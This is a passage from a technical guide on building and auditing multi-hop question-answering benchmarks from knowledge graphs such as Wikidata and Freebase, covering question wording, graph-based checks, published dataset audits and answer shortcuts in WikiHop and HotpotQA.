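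Ho and colleagues also tested whether their questions could be answered in one hop. They used a single-hop version of BERT, a 2018 language model, which looks for the answer in one paragraph at a time. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 55.9 on their dataset and 64.6 on HotpotQA. They concluded that many of their questions require several hops.

The way they divided the data makes this conclusion much weaker. They first ran the single-hop model on the whole dataset, where its average F1 was 86.7, and put every question it solved (154,878, or 80% of the total) into the training set. The development and test sets come from the remaining 20%, so the comparison with HotpotQA is evidence about the questions left after this filter and very little evidence about what the templates produce. Some of the solved questions were surely lucky guesses, because 31% of the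 answers in the dataset are "yes" or "no", but a new benchmark built with these templates would still probably contain many questions that a single-hop system can answer.

The filter also seems to push some test scores below chance. Comparison questions have two possible answers, so guessing should be right about half the time, but the baseline system was right on only 26% of the comparison questions and 18% of the bridge-comparison questions. The filter probably removed the questions where an easy guess works and kept those where that guess is wrong, so a system that makes similar guesses is usually wrong.

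### Details that change what a template measures

A builder can write the prompt as a question, such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?", or as an unfinished sentence, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Yang and colleagues use unfinished sentences because the answer should come next, so they can read off how probable each name is. This format suits a base model, which has only learned to continue text, but a true continuation may not be the answer, for instance "a songwriter too". Chat models handle questions better, but they often begin with introductory words, so the builder needs to ask for the answer alone.

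Dhankhar and colleagues' program starts a question with "Who is" if the answer is a person and "What is" otherwise. This choice must depend on the type of each answer, not just on the relation, because a company's founder is sometimes another company. Ho and colleagues' templates include a slot for the type, as in "Which [type] did [X] graduate from?", which the program can fill with "university" or "high school". A more specific type makes the question clearer, but it also makes the answer easier to guess because fewer candidates fit.

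Wikidata lists aliases for relations as well as for entities. Those for "founded by" include "co-founder", "established by" and "started by", which the builder can use to vary a question's wording. Each alias still needs a check, because "created by" fits a cartoon character better than a bank. Different entities can also share a name. Hernandez and colleagues keep questions with identical text if they concern different entities, such as London in England and London in Canada. Their systems receive the entity's identifier along with the question, which identifies the right London. A language model given only the text lacks that identifier, so the builder would have to add "Ontario" or drop the question.

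**Articles.** Putting "United States" into "the capital of [X]" leaves out the "the" before the country's name. The simplest remedy is to store the article with the name. Ho and colleagues' templates have a similar fault, producing phrases like "director of film The Big Money", and a fault in a template recurs in every question made from it. If a question is an unfinished sentence ending in "an", the article also reveals that the next word begins with a vowel sound.

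### Letting a language model write the question

A builder can give the chain to a language model and ask for a natural question instead of filling a template. This avoids most problems with articles and question words, but the model may write a question that doesn't match the chain.

In *GraphWalker*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace each intermediate entity with a label such as "entity_1" before giving the chain to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the model can't copy the bridge entity's name into the question. GPT-4o-mini then scores each question on whether it covers the whole chain, is relevant to it, and makes sense. They discard questions that average below 9 out of 10. Without this filter, the accuracy of the systems they trained on these questions fell from 68% to 46% on ComplexWebQuestions. This shows that the filter is useful for training data, but not that the questions which pass are faithful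 to their chains.

*KG-o1* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o and also replaces hidden entities with labels such as "#0". The prompt tells the model to replace these labels in the finished question with pronouns or phrases such as "his wife", to include all the information in the triplets, and to keep the answer out of the question. The model then has to break its question into smaller ones and match each to a triplet, to check that nothing is missing or extra.

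These rules did not catch every bad question. Two graduate students independently reviewed 387 finished questions, and each rejected about a fifth, mostly for ambiguity or wrong answers. One published example asks which two people dubbed the same film as "Batman-US", which is not the name of any performer. The name came from a strange entry in the graph, and the model had followed its instructions by including every triplet.

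Hernandez and colleagues tried automatic paraphrasing for KINSHIP and gave it up. The software turned "John" into "John the Baptist", left out relations, and sometimes replaced names with the words "entity" and "relation".

### Faults in the finished question

Whether a template or a model produced the wording, a few faults come up again and again.

The question may name the bridge entity, as in "Where did Miuccia Prada, the founder of Miu Miu, study?", which reads naturally but takes only one hop to answer. A program can search each question for the names and aliases of all the hidden entities, but it won't find a description that identifies an entity without naming it, such as "the 17th US president".

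An unfilled slot, as in "Where did the founder of #0 study?", makes the question unanswerable. Unfilled slots are easy to find by searching for brackets and number signs, but the builder should also search for words like "entity", given what happened to KINSHIP.

A changed relation is harder to spot. If "study" becomes "teach", the question "Where did the founder of Miu Miu teach?" is still good English and contains the right name. Dubey and colleagues measured how similar in meaning their questions were before and after rewriting, and the averages were between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. These averages suggest that rewriting mostly preserved meaning across the dataset, but a question with one wrong word can easily score high because the rest of the sentence is unchanged. Breaking the question down again, as Wang and colleagues do, is a more direct check.

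An attachment is ambiguous when part of a sentence could describe either of two things. LC-QuAD 2.0 has a question about the sister city of "Kansas City, which is located in the county of Seville Province". The clause should describe the sister city, Seville, but as written it puts Kansas City in Spain. Nested templates can create the same ambiguity whenever a phrase ends in a name and the next one begins with "which" or "that". Placing the description right after the word "city" fixes the problem, as in "Which city in Seville Province is a sister city of Kansas City?"

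Stilted wording can reveal the chain. A MegaWikiQA question gives every relation by its label and marks each step with "of", so a reader can work backwards from the name without thinking about what the sentence means. A good score on such questions shows that a system can follow explicit steps through the facts, but not that it would work out those steps from an ordinary question.

Smoother wording has the opposite risk, because it can drop hops. One of Xu and colleagues' chains goes from a basketball team to its location and then to a time zone, and the question is "In which time zone is the BYU Cougars men's basketball team located?" The question has no phrase for the bridge entity, so a model that associates the team with Utah can answer without identifying the city. A five-hop example goes from the Rotokas language to the Papuan languages, New Guinea, the Malay Archipelago, a film and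 finally its composer. The question, which had passed a manual check, asks who scored "a film about the island group home to the Rotokas language family". It omits New Guinea, and more than one film may well be about the archipelago.

The stilted version is safer for comparing chains of different lengths, because it states every relation and the number of hops means the same thing throughout. A builder who wants natural questions has to check whether the rewriting removed any hops, and should count the hops that the new wording requires instead of those in the original chain.

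## Checking each question against the graph

Once a chain has a question and an answer, the builder needs to check that all three fit together. There are four things to check, in this order:

1. Every triplet in the chain is true.
2. The query returns exactly the answers in the answer key.
3. Reaching the answer takes every hop.
4. The wording asks for what the query looks up.

A program can do most of the checking of answers and hops. The truth of the facts and the wording of the questions are harder to check, because the facts can't be verified from the graph alone and running queries doesn't test the wording.

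### Are the triplets true?

A low error rate in the graph leads to a higher one in the questions. If 3% of triplets are false and the errors are independent, both triplets in a two-hop chain are true 94% of the time (0.97²), and all four in a four-hop chain are true 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Accuracy would then fall with chain length even for a model that combined facts perfectly.

One way to find false triplets is to look for contradictions. If a graph lists one woman as both the sister and the mother of another, at least one of the two facts is wrong. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) built an automatic check for such contradictions. It caught 83% to 100% of the ones they planted, but they had planted most of them where other facts could expose them. The check can test a fact only if a second path connects the same two entities. In the small sets of facts that Jwa and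 colleagues selected for WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions, only 2.5% of the facts between named entities had such a path. Larger sets often contain more of these paths, so a builder who can search a whole graph should do better. But the check almost always missed wrong facts that were in the graph before the selection.

Another test is to look for a sentence that confirms the triplet, but many true facts fail it. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) covers systems that try to restore known facts that researchers have deleted from a graph. An ordinary text search found no supporting passage for 86% to 96% of the facts the systems restored correctly. A builder who keeps only confirmed triplets may therefore throw away most of the true ones.

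Fonseka and Jha (2026), in *Repair Before Reinforce*, look for false triplets by examining a model's mistakes. They extracted graphs about diabetes and gastroparesis from medical text, trained a model on one-hop questions from them, and had a language model judge the questions that the trained model kept getting wrong. Some failures meant that the model needed more training, while others pointed to a bad triplet, which they removed or set aside. The trained models then answered every remaining one-hop question correctly. That score is weak evidence that the remaining triplets are true, because a model can learn a plausible false fact as easily as a true one.

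For most builders, the practical option is to check a random sample of triplets by hand against a good source. If a sample of 200 contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%.

### Does the query return the stated answers?

The question "Where did the founder of Miu Miu study?" corresponds to this SPARQL query:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?founder ?university WHERE {
  :Miu_Miu   :founded_by    ?founder .
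  ?founder   :educated_at   ?university .
}
```

Words that start with a question mark are the blanks. Names that start with a colon stand in for Wikidata's codes (P112 for "founded by" and P69 for "educated at"). If the answer key is right and complete, the only row in the result is Miuccia Prada and the University of Milan.

The query returns the founder as well as the university so that unexpected results are easier to explain. If two rows have different founders, the chain splits at the first hop, and if they have the same founder, it splits at the second. The founder column also shows when a question with a single answer has two bridge entities, which matters when scoring the intermediate step.

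The program should compare all the query results with the full answer key. If it checks only that the expected answer is among the results, it will miss other correct answers, and a scorer will mark those wrong. Results from Wikidata can also be incomplete, because its usual shorthand for a relation returns only the values that editors have ranked highest. If they have marked a country's current head of government as preferred, the query returns only that name, although the graph also lists the predecessors. That works for "Who is the head of government?" but not for a question about anyone who has held the office.

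A query can also pass the comparison without looking anything up. *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (2026) describes repairs to a benchmark about computer-science publications, where 122 queries returned a value already written into the query. Another 24 queries didn't specify the order their results needed, so a reference answer could be an arbitrary slice of the matching rows. The paper's system scored 57.6% on the old benchmark and 79.0% on the repaired one.

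Consistent results are not always correct either. *AuthentiCity* (2026), a benchmark about 3D city models, uses a program to check that each query runs, gives the same result every time, and returns something unless the question is meant to have no answer. People then read 282 of the 1,394 questions and found a fault in how the queries tested whether two objects were near each other. The automatic checks had all missed it because a query with the wrong definition of "near" still runs and gives a consistent result.

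### Does the answer take every hop?

For a two-hop chain, the builder looks for a direct link between the head entity and the answer, in either direction:

```
SELECT ?relation WHERE {
  { :Miu_Miu ?relation :University_of_Milan . }
  UNION
  { :University_of_Milan ?relation :Miu_Miu . }
}
```

A three-hop chain also needs a search for routes of two links. The longer Miu Miu question asks where the headquarters of the founder's university is, and the answer is Milan:

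```
SELECT ?r1 ?middle ?r2 WHERE {
  :Miu_Miu   ?r1   ?middle .
  ?middle    ?r2   :Milan .
}
```

Miuccia Prada was born in Milan, so this query should find a route from Miu Miu to its founder to her birthplace, which skips the university. For a chain of k hops, the builder needs to search for routes of every length from 1 to k − 1, following each link in both directions. The number of routes grows quickly with length, so for longer chains it is faster to search outwards from both ends until the two searches meet. The builder should also check for a route of length zero, where the answer is the head entity.

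Some builders discard every question whose first and last entities are directly linked. *HiddenPathQA* (2026) gives the example "What disease can thalidomide help with?" The intended path goes from the drug to a protein it binds, then to the gene for that protein, and then to multiple myeloma, a cancer associated with the gene. But Wikidata lists multiple myeloma directly as a condition that thalidomide treats, so the question can be answered in one hop. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) applies the same rule to paths through a graph of about 20,000 triplets.

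The Miu Miu case is different because the shorter route answers a different question from the one the builder wrote. The founder's birthplace happens to be the city where her university has its headquarters. If the system must show its path through the graph, the question can stay. In a closed-book test it is better to drop it, since a model that associates everything about Miu Miu with Milan will answer correctly even if it hasn't learned where Prada studied. Dropping every question with a shorter route would be too strict for long chains, though, because most pairs of well-known entities in a dense graph have some short connection.

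### Does the wording match the query?

The program behind *Wikidata Search Traces* (2026) uses simple automatic checks to reject questions that contain the answer, the name of a hidden entity, or a Wikidata code. A language model then checks that each question states every condition, asks for the right thing, and reads naturally. Of 2,003 sets of linked facts that had passed the earlier checks, 1,498 (75%) led to an accepted question. The accepted questions include 227 that passed the checks on meaning but needed a waiver for style.

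*Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) has a useful scale for manual checks. A question gets "yes" if it preserves the logic of the query, "mostly" if it is slightly imprecise but takes the same steps, and "no" if a changed relation, entity, direction or condition probably alters the answer. Annotators gave the same rating for 75.8% of the questions. The sample had an unusually high share of rare, complicated queries, so agreement on ordinary chains may well be higher, but it is still sensible to have two people read each question.

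### An audit of 16 datasets

Many published benchmarks would fail these checks. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues read 300 questions from ComplexWebQuestions, 100 from WebQSP, and 60 from each of the other datasets. Two people experienced with such datasets reviewed every question separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged whether the answer was correct, the question was clear, and any accompanying query matched the question.

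On average, 57% of the items were correct. The figures for the two most popular benchmarks were lower, at 52% for WebQSP and 49.3% for ComplexWebQuestions, which inherits some of its faults from WebQSP. The errors were of six main kinds:

| Kind of error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" (WebQSP) | The answer key has a year, 2005 |
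| Outdated answer | "Who is the president of Peru now?" (WebQSP) | The key has Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016 |
| Incomplete answer | Which heraldic supporters are on the British coat of arms? (GraphQuestions) | The key has the lion but not the unicorn |
| Ambiguous question | "What does George Wilson do for a living?" (WebQSP) | Several athletes and fictional characters have this name |
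| Question too simple | "Who wrote the 1970 book 'Future Shock'?" (FreeBaseQA) | It takes one hop |
| Unanswerable question | "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" (WebQSP) | It asks for an opinion |

Some items have several faults. One ComplexWebQuestions item asks for the time zone of a place whose time zone is Central Western, and its answer key lists forms of government.

The figures for single datasets are rough. The lowest is 20% for MetaQA, a set of questions about films, but with a sample of 60 the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 32%. The paper's text also gives 25% for this dataset, and the rates in its table average 56%, not 57%. The larger samples are more reliable, with intervals of about 42% to 62% for WebQSP and 44% to 55% for ComplexWebQuestions, so it is safe to say that a large share of both is faulty.

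A bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues judged at least some answers against current facts. They marked one MetaQA item as wrong because its list of release dates for films by the director of *Rosemary's Baby* omits a film from 2023. MetaQA dates from 2018, so its graph doesn't include that film, and the answer key is correct for a system that answers from that graph. The low rate is a serious problem for anyone who asks a language model these questions without the graph, but less of one for anyone who uses the dataset's own graph.

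A dataset whose answers are mostly correct can still be a poor multi-hop test. FreeBaseQA scored 98.67% for correctness, but its questions are mostly simple lookups, and GPT-4o answered 90.39% of them correctly without seeing any graph.

### KGQAGen

Zhang and colleagues also built a pipeline, KGQAGen, that is meant to avoid these faults. It works as follows:

1. The program picks a starting entity from Wikipedia's list of vital articles, such as the Nobel Prize, and collects about 15 of its neighbours in Wikidata.
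2. GPT-4.1 decides whether these facts can support a clear question with at least two hops. If they can't, it names the entities worth exploring further, and the program adds 10 to 15 neighbours of each.
3. When there are enough facts, GPT-4.1 writes the question, the answers, the smallest set of facts that supports them, and a SPARQL query.
4. The program runs the query on Wikidata and accepts the question if the results match the answers exactly. If they don't, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, revises the query up to three times. The program discards the question if the results still don't match.

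The pipeline generated 15,451 questions, of which 10,787 (70%) passed the check. The researchers then read 300 of those that passed, using the same procedure as in their audit, and judged 289 (96%) correct, with an interval of about 94% to 98%.

This is far better than in the older datasets, but part of the gap is due to their age. The researchers checked their own questions soon after taking the facts from a fresh copy of Wikidata, so the answers had little time to become outdated, while WebQSP's answers had about nine years.

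The query check also misses some errors. It compares the query with the answers but not with the question, so the match between question and query depends on GPT-4.1 alone. Revision could make a mismatch worse, because GPT-4o-mini changes the query until it returns the expected answers, and may add a condition that isn't in the question. The instructions specify at least two hops, but no step searches for a shorter route. A builder who adopts KGQAGen should add that search and compare the question with the final query.

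### The PathQuestion audit

The result of a check also depends on which copy of the graph the builder runs it on. Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation*, using PathQuestion and PathQuestion-Large, two sets of two-hop and three-hop questions made from Freebase in 2018. Each set comes with a small graph, filtered for the task, and the larger graph it came from. PathQuestion's graphs have 3,377 and 375,444 triplets, and PathQuestion-Large's have 5,597 and 831,940.

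The researchers changed only the graph, keeping the questions, head entities, answer keys and annotated chains the same. They also grouped rewordings of the same problem into families and weighted each family equally, so that problems with many wordings didn't dominate the results.

Many of the chains are unnecessary. In PathQuestion-Large, the head entity is itself an accepted answer in 33.0% of records, so a system that returns it without following any relation gets them right. Of the dataset's three-hop paths, 95.2% visit some entity more than once, and 83.2% go to an entity and then straight back to the previous one. One question asks for "the recording of recording of Robin_Hood's recording", and its three-hop path never leaves Robin Hood. In PathQuestion, the head entity is an accepted answer in only 2.8% of records, but 47.9% of the three-hop paths still revisit an entity.

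The larger graph also has answers that are missing from the key. In PathQuestion, 2,158 of the 2,923 families (74%) gain at least one answer, as do 633 of the 1,530 families (41%) in PathQuestion-Large. One PathQuestion question asks for the child of the parent of Shah Shuja, a Mughal prince. In the small graph, the only answer is Shah Shuja himself. The large graph adds his brothers Aurangzeb, Dara Shikoh and Murad Baksh, the answers most readers would expect.

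Hernandez and colleagues then tested three small language models without special training and MINERVA, which was trained separately on each graph. Each system moves through the graph one link at a time, for up to three steps. They also included a random walk, which picks every link by chance. The table shows how often each system ended at a correct answer, in per cent. "Key" counts only the original answers, and "any" counts any entity at the end of the annotated chain of relations.

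| System | PathQuestion, small graph, key | PathQuestion, large graph, key | PathQuestion, large graph, any | PathQuestion-Large, small graph, key | PathQuestion-Large, large graph, key | PathQuestion-Large, large graph, any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 17.5 | 6.8 | 12.0 | 54.1 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.9 | 31.4 | 47.8 | 81.2 | 30.5 | 47.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 58.0 | 30.3 | 48.7 | 76.6 | 40.9 | 63.6 |
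| Gemma 4 E4B | 59.0 | 28.9 | 47.3 | 76.9 | 39.0 | 56.2 |
| MINERVA | 83.5 | 54.8 | 70.1 | 94.1 | 83.0 | 84.0 |

On the small graph of PathQuestion-Large, picking links at random is right more than half the time, so a score of 77% or 81% there is much less impressive than it looks. The small graph has an average of about four entities within three steps of the head entity, compared with about 38,000 in the large graph.

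Accuracy drops partly because some correct answers aren't in the key. Accepting these answers recovers about half of the loss for Qwen3 8B on PathQuestion. The rest of the drop comes mostly from having more links to choose from at each step, which is a legitimate way to make the task harder. On the large graph of PathQuestion-Large, MINERVA still reached a correct answer 83% of the time, but the overlap between its routes and the annotated chains fell from 0.73 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

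Some template wording is also inaccurate or ambiguous. PathQuestion's templates use "husband" as a synonym for "spouse", which leads to a question about the sex of "claudius's husband", where the bridge entity is a woman, Aelia Paetina. In PathQuestion-Large, "releases" stands for three Freebase relations, so the question doesn't determine which one to follow. An entity that fits the annotated chain may therefore not fit the question, and the "any" columns may count some wrong answers as right.

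The main lesson for benchmark builders is to check each question for other answers and shorter routes on the largest graph available, even if the benchmark will come with a small extract. Reporting a random walk's score beside the systems' scores also helps.

### When only one link is missing

Some benchmarks test whether a system can fill gaps in a graph. The builder hides some of the links, supplies the rest, and asks questions whose answers depend on at least one hidden link. A three-hop question may have only one hidden link, in which case the system can look up the other two.

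*Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* (Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question asking for an actor who performed in a film that was shot in New York City and distributed on Blu-ray. Each answer requires three links, from the film to the city, the format and the actor. A system has to predict only one of these links to find Kirsten Dunst through *Spider-Man 2*, because the other two are in the supplied graph, but it has to predict all three to find Andy Serkis through *King Kong*. A benchmark that labels both answers as the same type of question treats them as equally hard.

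They sorted the answers in two widely used benchmarks by the number of links that a system must predict, taking the easiest route when there were several. In FB15k-237, which comes from Freebase, the results for chain questions were as follows:

| Chain | One hidden link | Two hidden links | Three hidden links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 98.1% | 1.9% | – |
| Three hops | 97.2% | 2.7% | 0.1% |

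Across all the question types that can shrink this way, 86.8% to 98.3% of answers in FB15k-237 needed only one prediction. In NELL995, the other benchmark, the range was 49.5% to 98.5%.

Hiding links at random makes this almost inevitable. Suppose the builder hides 10% of the links, independently of one another. For a three-hop chain, the chances are:

- exactly one hidden link: 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 24.3%
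- exactly two: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%
- all three: 0.1³ = 0.1%

The other 72.9% of chains have no hidden link, so the benchmark leaves them out. Of the remaining chains, about 90% have one hidden link and 0.4% have three. The real figures are skewed even more toward one hidden link, partly because an answer that can be reached by several routes is counted only under the easiest.

The overall score then mostly reflects the questions with only one hidden link. Gregucci and colleagues measured mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of each correct answer in the system's ranking (here multiplied by 100). On three-hop chains in FB15k-237, a strong system called QTO scored 15.6 overall, 15.8 when one link was hidden, and 4.5 when two were. On a new version of the benchmark with equal numbers of questions for each number of hidden links, QTO scored 3.7 on three-hop chains.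 An equal mix of the old scores would average about 8, so the new questions are probably harder in other ways too.

An equal mix stops the easiest group from hiding the results for the others, though it isn't necessarily more realistic, since someone who uses a fairly complete graph may seldom need to predict more than one link. Easy cases can also hide the results for harder ones among ordinary two-hop questions if some prompts contain one of the two facts and leave the model to supply only the other. The builder should record how many facts the system must find for itself and report scores separately for each number.

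### What a graph check cannot catch

All the searches above assume that the graph is complete. A missing founder can hide a second answer, and a missing direct link between the head entity and the answer can make an unnecessary hop appear necessary. In PathQuestion, most question families have further answers that a check on the small graph can't find. A missing fact can also leave a valid question with no answer reachable through the graph.

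Running a query again on the same snapshot will never reveal an outdated fact, because the result can't change. The builder has to run the query on a newer copy of the graph and look at every question whose answer is different. Some differences will be corrections, some real changes in the world, and some new mistakes. Even a newer copy may lag behind events, so putting a date in the question is still safer. The repaired benchmark of computer-science publications comes with scripts that rebuild its dated graph, so that others can repeat the check.

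Finally, the text that the system reads may contradict the graph or omit the answer. Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, found both problems in InfoSeek, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Its answers come from Wikidata, but the systems look for them in Wikipedia articles. One question asks for the elevation of the Wright Brothers National Memorial. The answer key has 10 feet, but the article supplied with the benchmark doesn't give a height. In another case, the key gives the weight of a McLaren car as 1,302 kg and the article gives 1,301 kg. A Wikidata query would confirm both answers, so it wouldn't catch either problem.

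In a first pass with one language model, Ma and colleagues found that the text didn't support the answer for about 22% of InfoSeek questions. Since a model can overlook a fact in a long article, they removed a question as unsupported only if a second model agreed. Where the article gave a different value, they changed the answer key to match it. They kept 58,285 of the 71,335 questions (82%). Two people then answered 200 of the repaired questions from the articles alone, with 91.5% accuracy, so some faulty or unclear questions probably remain.

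In E-VQA, a second benchmark in the same study, only about 1% of cases had unsupported answers, because its builders took each answer from the article that the systems would later read. Builders who want to keep the graph as the source of the answers also need to check that the text supports each triplet before using it. The passage must state the relation as well as the answer's name, as Ho and colleagues' trouble with the Hrant Dink Foundation showed.

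## Shortcuts when the supporting text is supplied

Once each triplet has a passage that states it, the builder mixes those passages with distractors on similar topics. For "Where did the founder of Miu Miu study?", one supporting passage could say that Miuccia Prada founded Miu Miu and another that she attended the University of Milan. The builder might add eight passages about other fashion houses and designers and shuffle all ten. The model should find Prada's name in the passage about Miu Miu and use it to find the passage about her.

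A model can often skip the passage about Miu Miu. The passage about Miuccia Prada may mention that she founded the company, and then that passage alone answers the whole question. If no other passage discusses anyone's education, the model can find the answer by searching for words related to "study". If the ten passages name only one university, the model only needs to know that the answer must be a university. If the benchmark lists candidate answers, the model can rule out everything that isn't a place of study, or pick the candidate that is most often right.

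Most of these shortcuts depend on the distractors as much as on the question. Adding passages about two other designers who attended different universities would block the shortcuts that rely on matching words or answer type. The added passages wouldn't help if the passage about Prada contained both facts, and the builder would then have to shorten that passage or drop the question.

### WikiHop

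WikiHop is an early benchmark that paired Wikidata triplets with several documents. Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, describe both how they built it and what went wrong. Each question is a triplet with its object missing, such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?), and the program makes the set of documents as follows:

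1. It discards the triplet if the subject's own Wikipedia article states the answer. Only the first paragraph of each article counts.
2. It starts from the subject's article and follows links to other articles, in chains of up to three.
3. It looks for the right answer and for wrong answers of the same type. For "country", these are all the entities that appear as the object of a "country" triplet.
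4. Every article on the way to a right or wrong answer becomes one of the supplied documents, and the answers it reached become the candidates.

A reader can learn from one article that the gardens are in Mumbai and from another that Mumbai is in India, while other articles mention other countries. The average question has about 14 documents and 20 candidates. Wikidata supplies only the answer. The intermediate steps come from links between articles, so the linked articles may not state a connected series of facts.

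The first version of the dataset had two serious shortcuts. The United States was the answer to most of the "country" questions, so Welbl and colleagues limited each answer to 0.1% of the dataset and left out articles about the United States. The answer could also be guessed from the presence of certain documents. If the article about London was supplied, for example, the answer was usually the United Kingdom, whatever the question.

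To measure this, they counted how often each article appeared in training questions with each answer. A baseline that ignored the question and chose the candidate with the highest count was right 74.6% of the time. They then discarded every question containing an article and a candidate if that candidate had been the correct answer in more than 20 questions with that article. This removed 92% of the training questions, leaving 43,738 of 527,773.

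| Baseline | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate that most often goes with one of the documents | 74.6% | 36.7% |
| Most common answer for the relation | 41.2% | 38.8% |
| Best keyword match in a single document | 43.8% | 25.6% |

Shortcuts were still useful after filtering. Always choosing the most common answer for the relation was right about 39% of the time, compared with 11.5% for a random choice. BiDAF, a neural reading system of the time, scored 42.9%, only four points more than the most common answer.

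Masking worked better, without discarding any questions. Welbl and colleagues replaced every candidate's name with a placeholder such as "MASK7", which stayed the same within a question but changed between questions. The two baselines that rely on frequent answers fell to 12.0% and 7.4%, no better than chance, while BiDAF rose to 54.5%. Part of that rise probably arose because the placeholders are single words, which are easier to extract than long names.

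If all the candidates have the same type, a model can't find the answer by type alone, but more than one candidate may be valid. In a sample of 100 WikiHop questions, the documents plausibly supported more than one candidate in 26. West Suffolk, for instance, belongs to both Suffolk and England. *HiddenPathQA* also takes its three wrong options from entities of the right type, no more than three hops away in Wikidata, but excludes any that lie on an equivalent path. Its builders then read the questions to confirm that these options are wrong.

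Many of WikiHop's questions needed only one document. Crowd workers read the chain of articles behind each answer. Where they agreed that the text supported the answer, they judged a single document sufficient in 44.1% of cases. One question asks for the citizenship of Witold Cichy. His article calls him a "Polish footballer", which is enough to answer the question, but it passed the check because it doesn't contain the word "Poland".

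Welbl and colleagues also ran an early passage-removal test, deleting every document that mentioned no candidate answer, which usually broke the chain at its start. BiDAF's accuracy on masked questions fell from 54.5% to 44.6%, which they took as evidence that the model combined documents. But on questions that crowd workers had confirmed as needing several documents, its accuracy fell only from 59.8% to 57.7%, and a second system, FastQA, did slightly better after the deletion. Most of the correct answers evidently didn't depend on the deleted documents.

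Removing the distractors instead had a much larger effect. With only the documents on the correct chain, BiDAF scored 81.2% on masked WikiHop questions. On MedHop, a companion set about which drugs interact, it scored 99.3%, even though the drugs' names were hidden. The MedHop documents on the correct chain tend to mention only one candidate drug, so a system that recognises drug placeholders usually has only one candidate to choose from.

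### Single-passage models on HotpotQA

Researchers have studied these shortcuts most closely in HotpotQA. Crowd workers wrote its 113,000 questions after reading pairs of Wikipedia passages, without a knowledge graph or templates. Its failures therefore show what can go wrong when a benchmark supplies text, but they are not evidence of a fault in knowledge graphs. The workers saw only the two passages and not the eight distractors, which a program added later by matching words with the question, so they could not know whether a question would still need both passages when all ten were supplied.

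Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) and Chen and Durrett (2019) used models that could read only one passage at a time. Such a model can't carry a name from one passage to another, so a correct answer shows that the question didn't require that step. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) used a similar model, in which one part picks the passage most likely to contain the answer and another answers from that passage alone.

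After training on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, this model had an F1 score of 64.8. A system of the same design that could read several passages together scored 74.9, so reading them together added only about 10 points. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions do come from a graph, the scores were 60.1 and 79.5. Ho and colleagues had already moved the questions that their own single-hop model could solve into the training set, so the newer model must have used shortcuts that the older one did not.

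### Adversarial passages

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested whether a system that could read all the passages was using the shortcut. One HotpotQA question asks what the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel was voted by the IFFHS, a football statistics body, in 1992. The system is meant to identify the father, Peter Schmeichel, first. But only the passage about him mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so the system can easily find the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", without knowing who the father is. Jiang and Bansal read 50 questions that need a bridge entity and found this shortcut in 26.

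To block it, they added fake passages that matched the last part of the question but concerned a different entity. For example, one question asks where the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, and the answer is Mumbai. The program makes a fake passage in three steps:

1. It copies the passage that contains the answer.
2. It replaces the answer with a similar word, here "Delhi".
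3. It replaces the name of the bridge entity with an unrelated title, here "Valencia Street Circuit".

The fake passage describes a company called Valencia Street Circuit with headquarters in Delhi. A model that has identified Warrier's employer can ignore it, but a model that only looks for a headquarters has two answers to choose from. In a sample of 50 altered questions, none of the fake passages contradicted the original answer.

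The table gives the exact-match score, the percentage of answers that match the reference answer word for word. The first system reads the passages with no special handling of hops. The second is the same system, also trained to mark the sentences that support its answer. The third has a component that focuses on a different part of the question at each hop.

| System | Ordinary training, original passages | Ordinary training, with fakes | Trained on fakes, original passages | Trained on fakes, with fakes |
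|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 42.3 | 26.7 | 41.6 | 37.7 |
| One-hop, marks its evidence | 43.1 | 34.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| Two-hop | 47.7 | 34.7 | 45.7 | 40.7 |

The one-hop system lost 15.6 points. About 21% of the questions are comparisons, which Jiang and Bansal left unchanged, so the loss on the remaining questions was about 20 points (15.6 ÷ 0.79). Training on fake passages recovered most of the loss.

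This kind of fix can create a new shortcut. The unrelated titles appeared in no other passage, so a system could have learned to avoid any passage whose title occurs only once. Jiang and Bansal therefore added a real passage containing each of these titles and removed an ordinary distractor to make room.

Adding fake passages doesn't fix a question that one passage answers completely. One question asks who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single passage about *The Babadook* both identifies it as her debut and names the producers. A better precaution is to keep the last step of the question vague. "What government position was held by..." offers few words to match, and a distractor about another official is easy to find. "Voted to be by the IFFHS in 1992" is so specific that it identifies the answer without the first hop.

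### Disconnected reasoning

A single-passage test misses some shortcuts. If a benchmark requires the supporting passages as well as the answer, a model could mark the passage about Miu Miu as relevant because the question contains that name, and separately choose "University of Milan" because it is the only university mentioned. It would get full marks without using Prada's name to connect the two passages.

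In an earlier paper (2020), Trivedi and colleagues called this disconnected reasoning. Their test gives a model the supporting passages separately and combines what it finds in each. If the combined result is right, the question didn't require connecting information between the passages. With this restriction, a model scored 68.8 on HotpotQA and 63.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

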